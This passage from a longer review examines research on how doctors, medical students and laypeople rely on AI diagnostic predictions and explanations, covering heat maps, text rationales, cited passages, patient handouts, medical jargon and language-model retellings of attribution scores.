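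First, doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, which left little room to fall, while laypeople's started near 70%. Second, the two tasks differ in how a change of mind affects accuracy. Laypeople chose between two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction was right, and every switch to the AI's answer lowered accuracy. A doctor who wrote psoriasis and then switched to the AI's equally wrong suggestion of eczema was over-relying on the AI, but the switch did not change the doctor's accuracy.

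The doctors also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, though copying the AI every time would have made it right about 79% of the time. Their lists of three diagnoses contained the right answer about 60% of the time. Many of them seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own. People who follow an AI this little will not be badly misled by it, but they also miss much of its benefit.

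Text did have one advantage for doctors, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 without the AI but 0.49 with text, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, text weakened this relation when the AI was wrong. The benefit for doctors could matter in practice even if their diagnoses do not improve, because a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis can refer the patient to a specialist.

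### Medical students on the doctors' task

Laypeople and doctors did different tasks, so comparing them cannot show what expertise contributes. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.

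The statistics in the preprint are more modest. Participants counted as deferential if the AI was also right on every diagnosis they got right. After adjustment for background, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points higher among people who rated themselves less knowledgeable about skin disease than among those who rated themselves more so. Participants who did better on a short set of non-medical reasoning puzzles were also less deferential, so domain knowledge was probably not the only thing that protected people.

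This measure does not distinguish deference from a lack of skill. Suppose a doctor never looks at the AI's output and has an 11.5% chance of naming each disease correctly. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, the doctor will fail on both 78% of the time and count as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would therefore look more deferential even if they followed the AI no more often. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others), because some of them would have got the two difficult photographs wrong anyway.

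The comparison also combines all four displays, so it does not show whether expertise protects people from persuasive text in particular. No laypeople attempted the doctors' task. The students' results make it more likely that medical knowledge reduces over-reliance, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Seeing the AI first

Columbia DBMI also reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, especially doctors who read text explanations. In the preprint, the share of deferential doctors in that group was 19 points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. However, the difference for doctors was not significant in the adjusted analysis, and the average increase of 8.4 points among laypeople was not significant either. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders.

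Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is still reasonable, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for clinicians. It takes little effort and gives people something to compare with the AI's answer. But a first judgement is a useful safeguard only if it is reasonably good, and a layperson's first judgement of a hospital note may be close to a guess.

### Chest X-rays and persuasive text

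People with medical training did follow misleading text in a task that could measure over-reliance. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion was a measurable mistake.

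Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a text explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, though the same classifier had made all the predictions.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people shown only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people shown heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people shown both. Participants also liked text best, as the clinicians had in the surveys on hospital notes. They ranked the heat map last, below no explanation, and believed the AI behind it was 17% less accurate than the one behind the text.

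Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct, which is separate from whether the prediction was correct. A text can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Such texts were the most misleading. When the AI was wrong but its text was comparatively accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. People who checked claims against contracts had a similar difficulty when the highlights marked the right clause but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

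Poor explanations could also be useful, because when the AI was wrong, a heat map covering an implausible region helped people notice the mistake. Doctors' preference for plausible heat maps helps them in such cases. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the prediction, combining text with a heat map gave the best results, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, possibly because the heat map lets a doctor check whether the text describes the right part of the lung. Many of these differences are significant only at the 0.05 level, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

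Kayser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who reviewed X-rays outside their speciality. The paper's title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, limits the claim to correct advice. The finding fits Kayser's results, since a doctor who knows some radiology can use a well-placed heat map, but it does not show how the same doctors fare when the advice is wrong.

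### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Text explanations did better in a 2026 experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

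Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

Their data on wrong diagnoses give little support to that explanation. The radiologists agreed with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time after reading its reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time after seeing only the brief output, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them spot the errors. The reasoning had its clearest effect when a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation. Radiologists accepted these diagnoses 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of the time with the brief output.

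GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% for the brief version. This difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where every version was right or every version was wrong, but this left out the cases in which the format could matter most.

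The list of five diagnoses had the worst results when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists repeated its mistaken first suggestion between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop considering others. Some of the agreement may not be over-reliance, because each radiologist answered only once per case and some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help.

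Explanations can also help some specialists but not others. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, but 20 did worse.

### Cited passages that seem to support a wrong answer

The experiment most similar to reading a highlighted clinical document used no images. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question, the doctor saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the textbook and guideline passages it cited, with the sentences relevant to the question highlighted. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

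A language model chose the highlighted sentences by topic, without being given CORA's answer. The highlights helped doctors find relevant text, but they were not feature attributions and did not show what had influenced the answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right at first and CORA was wrong:

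| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No passage supported CORA | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one passage supported CORA | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Two thirds of these specialists, who were reading about their own field, gave up a correct answer when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like evidence for an answer it does not establish. This problem is harder to notice than an irrelevant passage, and readers need domain knowledge to see that the passage is relevant at all.

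Causation could also run in the opposite direction. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already starting to agree with it may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, but people cannot always do so. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the citations, and no group saw CORA's answer without them. With only 48 decisions, the percentages are imprecise. Still, the contrast is too large for chance alone to explain, and it shows that these doctors did not defer to CORA indiscriminately.

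### From photographs to hospital notes

A highlight on a hospital note is more like the heat map in the mole experiment than the text explanation, since it marks a place without giving a reason. If the resemblance holds, adding highlights to a prediction of death or a long stay would change laypeople's answers only slightly, and removing them would not prevent over-reliance, because a wrong prediction would still mislead people on its own. Word highlights may persuade people somewhat more than heat maps did, however, because almost everyone finds a phrase like "cardiac arrest" alarming, while a coloured patch of skin has no meaning by itself.

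The findings about text apply more directly to written rationales for clinical predictions, such as those in Hou and Wang's survey. Laypeople would find these harder to check than the explanations about moles. They could compare "the shape of one half does not match the other half" with the photograph, but they have no similar way to check a statement about lactate. They might therefore defer to the AI more, or they might find the unfamiliar terms less convincing than a description of shape and colour.

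Kayser's results suggest showing clinicians a rationale together with highlights in the note, so that they can check one against the other. The dermatologists who used CORA had both a cited passage and highlighted sentences, and they still gave up correct answers. But those highlights marked whatever was relevant to the question, so they could not reveal a mismatch between CORA's answer and the grounds for it.

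Clinical-text models can also be wrong much more often than the mole classifier. With one wording of the question, the model that Zhan and colleagues tested predicted death so often that at most 47% of its predictions for the cancer patients could have been right. That is well below the accuracy of about 60% at which the AI would have neither helped nor harmed laypeople's judgements in the mole experiment. If laypeople relied on such a model to the same extent, its predictions would make their judgements worse, and a well-written explanation would make them worse still.

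## Explanations written for patients and attempts to make them understandable

In the skin and X-ray experiments, researchers chose what each person saw. In a real product, developers usually make that choice, and they may understand attribution methods well but know little about patients. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students in a software engineering and machine learning course to explain a medical AI system to its users. Most people on the course had already worked or interned in one of those fields. The researchers judged that people would need machine-learning knowledge to understand 88% of the solutions.

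### A handout about an eye scan

The system was an imaginary low-cost device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A model grades a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe), and nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and had about eight hours to write a general explanation of the system, such as a handbook, and an explanation of one person's result, such as a printed handout. Their course had covered explanation methods, but not the disease or how to talk to patients.

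Students in both experiments also received a written policy that called for plain language. The detailed version set an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. In the first experiment, 124 students received either one sentence or a detailed list of requirements, with or without a stated purpose, and were not graded on following it. In the second, 70 students received the detailed version and were graded on following it.

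The wording of the policy made little difference. Grading led more students to include required items, such as the system's limitations, but did not make the explanations easier to understand. In the first experiment, 87.7% of the handouts for patients required machine-learning knowledge, compared with 85.7% in the second. Only four explanations met the reading level. Every student had some policy, so the experiments provide no comparison with explanations written without one.

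Nearly all the individual explanations in the first experiment included a picture of the eye with highlighted areas, but almost half did not explain what those areas meant. One handout attributed the result to a feature called "image_embedding_973", a name that would help neither patients nor eye surgeons understand the result.

Across both experiments, 22% of the individual explanations meant for patients depended on medical terms such as "neovascularization" (the growth of new blood vessels) and "microaneurysms" (tiny bulges in blood vessels). A much larger share depended on machine-learning knowledge, probably because the students wrote in the vocabulary they knew. Hospital notes already contain medical terms, and highlighting will carry them into the explanation no matter who designs it. The 22% is therefore a poor guide to how often a patient would meet an unfamiliar term in a highlighted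 note.

Nahar and colleagues made these judgements themselves. They had interviewed patients, medical professionals and regulators while preparing the study, but they did not ask patients or nurses to read the finished explanations. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40 solutions, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but patients might have used different criteria. The team concedes that it may be more critical than the average user. The general finding probably holds, since few patients would know what a "confusion matrix" is, but the 88% figure reflects the researchers' informed opinion because the study did not test patients' comprehension.

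A few students wrote good handouts. One student named the disease, described it as the growth of abnormal blood vessels that can lead to blindness, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Even the good handouts contained more than the clinicians the team interviewed would have wanted. The clinicians preferred the result, the next step and a number to call, with no highlighted picture, or at most some reference images of the disease at each stage. Patients need an attribution if they want to question the result, but may not if they only need to know what to do next.

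### How much of a hospital note a layperson can read

People need to know 95% to 98% of the words in a text to follow it accurately, according to research cited in *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* (2024). Lalor, Levy and colleagues showed 20 sentences from hospital records to 270 people who did not work in health care and asked them to mark the terms they did not know. On average, people marked 25.6% of the 325 terms that remained after the researchers set aside common words.

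That is about 83 terms, or four per sentence. The sentences contained 904 words, so even if each marked term had only one unfamiliar word, the average person knew only about 91% of the words. General education did not help, since people with a master's degree or higher marked 26.3% of the terms and people with a high-school education or less marked 25.3%.

The true gap may be wider, because people can mark only the words they realise they do not know. "Positive" and "progressing" look familiar, but a positive test is often bad news and a progressing disease is getting worse. The study did not check whether people understood the terms they left unmarked. Six experts predicted that laypeople would not know 59% of the terms. Lalor and colleagues attribute this to the experts marking terms liberally, which is reasonable for people compiling a dictionary, but laypeople's overconfidence could explain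 some of the difference.

Abbreviations cause a further problem because looking them up may not settle what they mean. "MAP" can stand for mean arterial pressure or muscle action potential, and a reader needs some medical knowledge to tell which one fits the sentence.

Highlighting can make unfamiliar words a bigger problem for patients. In running text, they can skip such a word and still get the gist, but a highlight marks it as important. In the discharge summaries that Miok and colleagues studied, for example, the highlighted word could be "ureteral".

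### Plain definitions

The most direct remedy is to define the terms. NoteAid, the system for which the six experts write definitions, has about 30,000 of them, written at a fourth- to seventh-grade reading level, and links them to terms in a patient's record. This addresses the layperson's problem with vocabulary, and *MedJEx* showed that definitions improve measured comprehension. But its comprehension questions were about the health record and did not test whether people could tell when a model had misread it.

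Writing definitions by hand is slow, so developers may want a language model to supply them. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, gave two small models, each with eight billion parameters, a term in a sentence from a patient's record and five definitions to choose from. The wrong definitions were deliberately similar to the right one. A general-purpose model chose correctly 76.1% of the time, while a version with extra medical training scored 74.1% and was more overconfident. Larger models should do better, but the patients who need a definition are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

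### Grouping words into medical concepts

Another approach is to score medical concepts instead of words. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020) begins by matching phrases in a text to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 100 medical vocabularies. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can then count as the same concept. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020) also begins with this matching, then looks for sets of concepts that tend to occur with each of the classifier's outputs. It explains a prediction by listing the sets found in the text being classified.

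This should give a tidier explanation than LIME's, because a word like "and" matches no medical entry. But if the classifier did respond to "and" or to a line of underscores, an explanation made only of medical concepts cannot show it, and the doctor sees a sensible list with no sign that something was wrong.

Mu and Chen avoid this by taking the concepts from inside the network. They train a dictionary like the one that Wu and colleagues used for medical codes, with 8,192 entries, of which about 64 are active for each token. A language model reads the passages in which an entry is most active, describes what they have in common, and labels the entry as medically relevant or as an artefact, such as a template. If it assigns a standard diagnosis code, it must choose from a list retrieved from the official database, so it cannot make one up. The score of entry *j* for a note is

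$$A_j = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\langle \nabla_t s,\; w_j \rangle$$

Here *z* is how strongly the entry is present at position *t*, *w* is the entry's list of numbers, and ∇*s* is how steeply the model's raw score for death changes when the numbers stored at that position change. The result estimates how far the score would fall if the entry were removed from the note. This approximates occlusion for concepts without thousands of separate runs. On 30 notes, the estimated ranking of concepts correlated at 0.976 with the ranking from actually removing them.

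That is good evidence that the scores are faithful to the network, but it does not test the labels. A doctor and a trainee had trouble interpreting the entries in Wu and colleagues' dictionary, and a language model can write a confident-sounding description of an entry that has no clear meaning. Names and diagnosis codes also suit a doctor better than a patient.

Mu and Chen go further by subtracting the artefact entries during training so the model learns to predict without them. In one real note, this corrected a false alarm. Removing an error is better than helping someone spot it, provided the language model has not labelled a real warning sign as an artefact.

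It can be unclear why a word is predictive until someone finds the pattern behind it. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines words such as "Chicago", which is more common in fake reviews of Chicago hotels than in real ones. Qu, Guo and Wang gave language models 30 such words and asked what writing habits might explain them. For "Chicago", the models proposed that fake reviews rely on prominent place and brand names. To check whether the patterns were real, the researchers gave them to four language models classifying 1,600 reviews. Accuracy rose by two to five percentage points in every case.

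Qu and colleagues report that the patterns also helped people understand the cues. A glossary could not do this for a word like "Chicago", which everyone already knows. Similar patterns might help with the capitalised "Your" in discharge summaries. But the check shows only that the patterns as a group are true of the reviews, not that each one is true or that a classifier used it.

### Scoring explanations against what experts look for

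Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) try to improve written explanations in *T-FIX* by measuring how closely the explanations match expert reasoning. They worked with ten experts on seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature, and the experts corrected it, leaving about 90% unchanged. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 raises the risk.

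Another language model then scores each explanation. It splits the text into separate claims, gives no credit to claims that the patient's data do not support, and compares the rest with the criteria. A full match earns 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0. Each claim keeps its best score, and the explanation's score is the average:

$$\text{T-FIX} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k a_{ik}$$

Suppose an explanation for a high sepsis risk makes four claims, with scores in parentheses: the patient is 70 (1), has a raised temperature (0.5), looks distressed, which is not in the data (0), and came in on a Tuesday (0). The overall score is the average, 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. If the model did rely on the day of arrival, leaving out that claim would raise the score to 0.5 but make the explanation less faithful. *T-FIX* measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on irrelevant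 details will score poorly.

When Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations from six recent language models, sepsis was among the hardest tasks, with average scores between 0.30 and 0.56. Most scores in psychology and cosmology were above 0.63. The scores were not consistently related to the accuracy of the models' answers, so a doctor could not treat an expert-sounding explanation as a sign that the prediction was right.

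The method is meant for experts, who want reasons they can check against their own knowledge. It may save them from reading irrelevant claims. But the doctors in Han and colleagues' study overrated plausible heat maps with low faithfulness scores, and training models to score well on *T-FIX* could encourage the same mistake with text. Havaldar and colleagues leave the effect on practitioners' decisions to future studies.

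### Showing typical examples

One remedy has helped laypeople catch a model's errors, though with images rather than text. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, returned to the Kannada digits that English speakers had found hard to check. In their earlier study, each classification came with the three most similar digits from the training data. These examples are unhelpful when the network is wrong. If it mistakes a badly written 4 for a 5, the most similar 5s will be ones that look like a 4, and the mistake will seem reasonable.

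The new method selects typical examples instead. It uses LIME to find the parts of each image that matter for a given digit, then keeps those that matter across many images of that digit. It builds a standard version of the digit by taking the median of every pixel, then shows the three training images that differ least from this version in the important parts.

In the test, 98 people judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong. One group saw the most similar examples and the other saw typical ones.

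| Average result | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| How correct wrong classifications seemed (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct right classifications seemed (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Share of mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per classification | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong classifications (1–5) | 3.27 | 3.11 |

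People shown typical examples were more sceptical of errors without becoming more suspicious of correct answers. They did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the improvement. The gain was modest, and an average of 2.49 for wrong classifications is still not far below the midpoint of 3.

The formula that ranks the examples does not include the image being classified. If the method ranks every training image of the predicted digit, as Ford and Keane describe, it will show the same three images each time the network predicts a 5. Those images then work as a reference sheet, much like the images of each disease stage that clinicians suggested for the eye-scan handout, and that may be what a layperson needs.

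This seems harder to do for a hospital note. A layperson can compare two shapes at a glance, but three typical notes about patients with long stays would contain even more unfamiliar terms.

### Telling laypeople what the model gets wrong

Developers can also warn people about a model before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an AI system for detecting melanoma. For each of 15 skin photographs, participants saw a melanoma score, a score estimating the prediction's reliability, and a heat map. Beforehand, some saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

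The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on people's trust in individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples. It did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues conclude that which cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told.

Part of the evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance, often on the set of cases that person saw. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gaps would have differed between sets even if everyone had given every prediction the same trust rating. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings, and the introductions added 5.4%.

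Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them whether the AI had been right. A dermatologist might have judged this from the photographs, but a layperson had only the AI's own scores, the heat map and a short lesson on the ABCDE rule.

The warning is about how the model behaves, which medical knowledge does not cover, so it could also be useful to doctors. But participants only rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, without making any diagnoses, so the study cannot show whether the warning would have helped them reject a wrong prediction.

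### Plainer wording for a wrong explanation

Language models can turn an attribution into ordinary sentences, which removes both the jargon and the numbers. This can go wrong, as in the invented note, where "troponin rise" had the largest SHAP score and the whole phrase "no troponin rise" raised the model's risk estimate slightly, from 0.30 to 0.35.

A careless retelling might be "Your blood test showed signs of heart damage, which raises your risk." This is easy to understand but false. A more careful one might be "Your blood test showed no sign of heart damage, which lowers your risk." This is correct about the patient and sounds right to a doctor, but it is wrong about the model, which raised its risk estimate. A language model could easily write the second version because it is consistent with medical textbooks.

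A faithful retelling would include the fact that the model rated the patient's risk slightly higher after a reassuring test result. This is rightly puzzling, because the model may be mishandling the word "no". Rewording the sentence so that it seems to make sense removes the only clue that might have led someone to check.

Plain wording helps people understand what an explanation means, but it does not correct a wrong prediction or an unfaithful attribution, and the rewriting can add new mistakes. A patient who does not understand "troponin rise" shown in red might ask a doctor about it, but a clear sentence leaves them with no obvious question to ask. In the skin experiment, fluent text made laypeople follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. The public found QCancer's sentences clearer than its SHAP chart but did not reliably know what the percentages meant.

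### Testing the retellings

Retelling SHAP scores as stories can help people understand a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from such stories than from the scores alone. General users also found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases, but the stories did not change how often people agreed with the AI. The laypeople who tried *ContextualSHAP* also reported understanding more, but that evidence comes from ratings and interviews about how understandable the explanations seemed.

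In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons did not improve people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral reasons than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive reasons did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them off-putting.

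These topics required no specialist knowledge, and participants learned after every answer whether they were right. A patient reading about lactate has neither advantage. However, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions rather than restating an attribution, so the result only partly applies here.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested retold SHAP scores with language models as judges in place of people. The scores came from a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. In one test, the researchers corrupted the past readings so that they no longer fitted the season, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of the bad forecasts without a retelling, but only 15% with one. The retellings were faithful to the SHAP scores, but they described the corrupted readings as though they made sense.

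In another test, some judges received a text written for a different week. They were about as confident as judges with the right text (3.90 versus 3.95 out of 5) and about as accurate. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having any text, even a mismatched one, raises confidence. The evidence for that is thin, since confidence without any text was 3.81 and the increase from the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suspect that people would be misled even more than language models, but this can't be tested with language models alone.

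### A language model that objects

In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model should act as a devil's advocate instead of just retelling explanations. It would point out where an explanation is uncertain, where two methods disagree, or which small change would reverse the prediction. They review several small studies in which people liked retold attributions, and a larger one by He and colleagues, in which 306 people judged loan applications. In the larger study, a chatbot that answered questions about the model increased people's trust even when the model was wrong.

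For the invented note, it could report that "troponin rise" scores +0.175 with SHAP but only +0.05 with occlusion. This addresses the difficulty doctors and patients share, that they don't know what the score measures. A doctor could then look at the blood test and decide whether the risk makes sense. A patient would learn that the explanation is shaky but would have no way to judge the risk.

Suh and colleagues offer sample instructions for such a model and say these still need to be tested. A fair test would need to count the correct predictions that people abandon as well as the wrong ones they catch, because a language model can produce a reasonable-sounding objection to almost anything. Users may also dislike such a model. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think harder about an AI's advice helped them when the advice was wrong, but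 people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A company that chose explanations based on user ratings would probably have rejected those designs.
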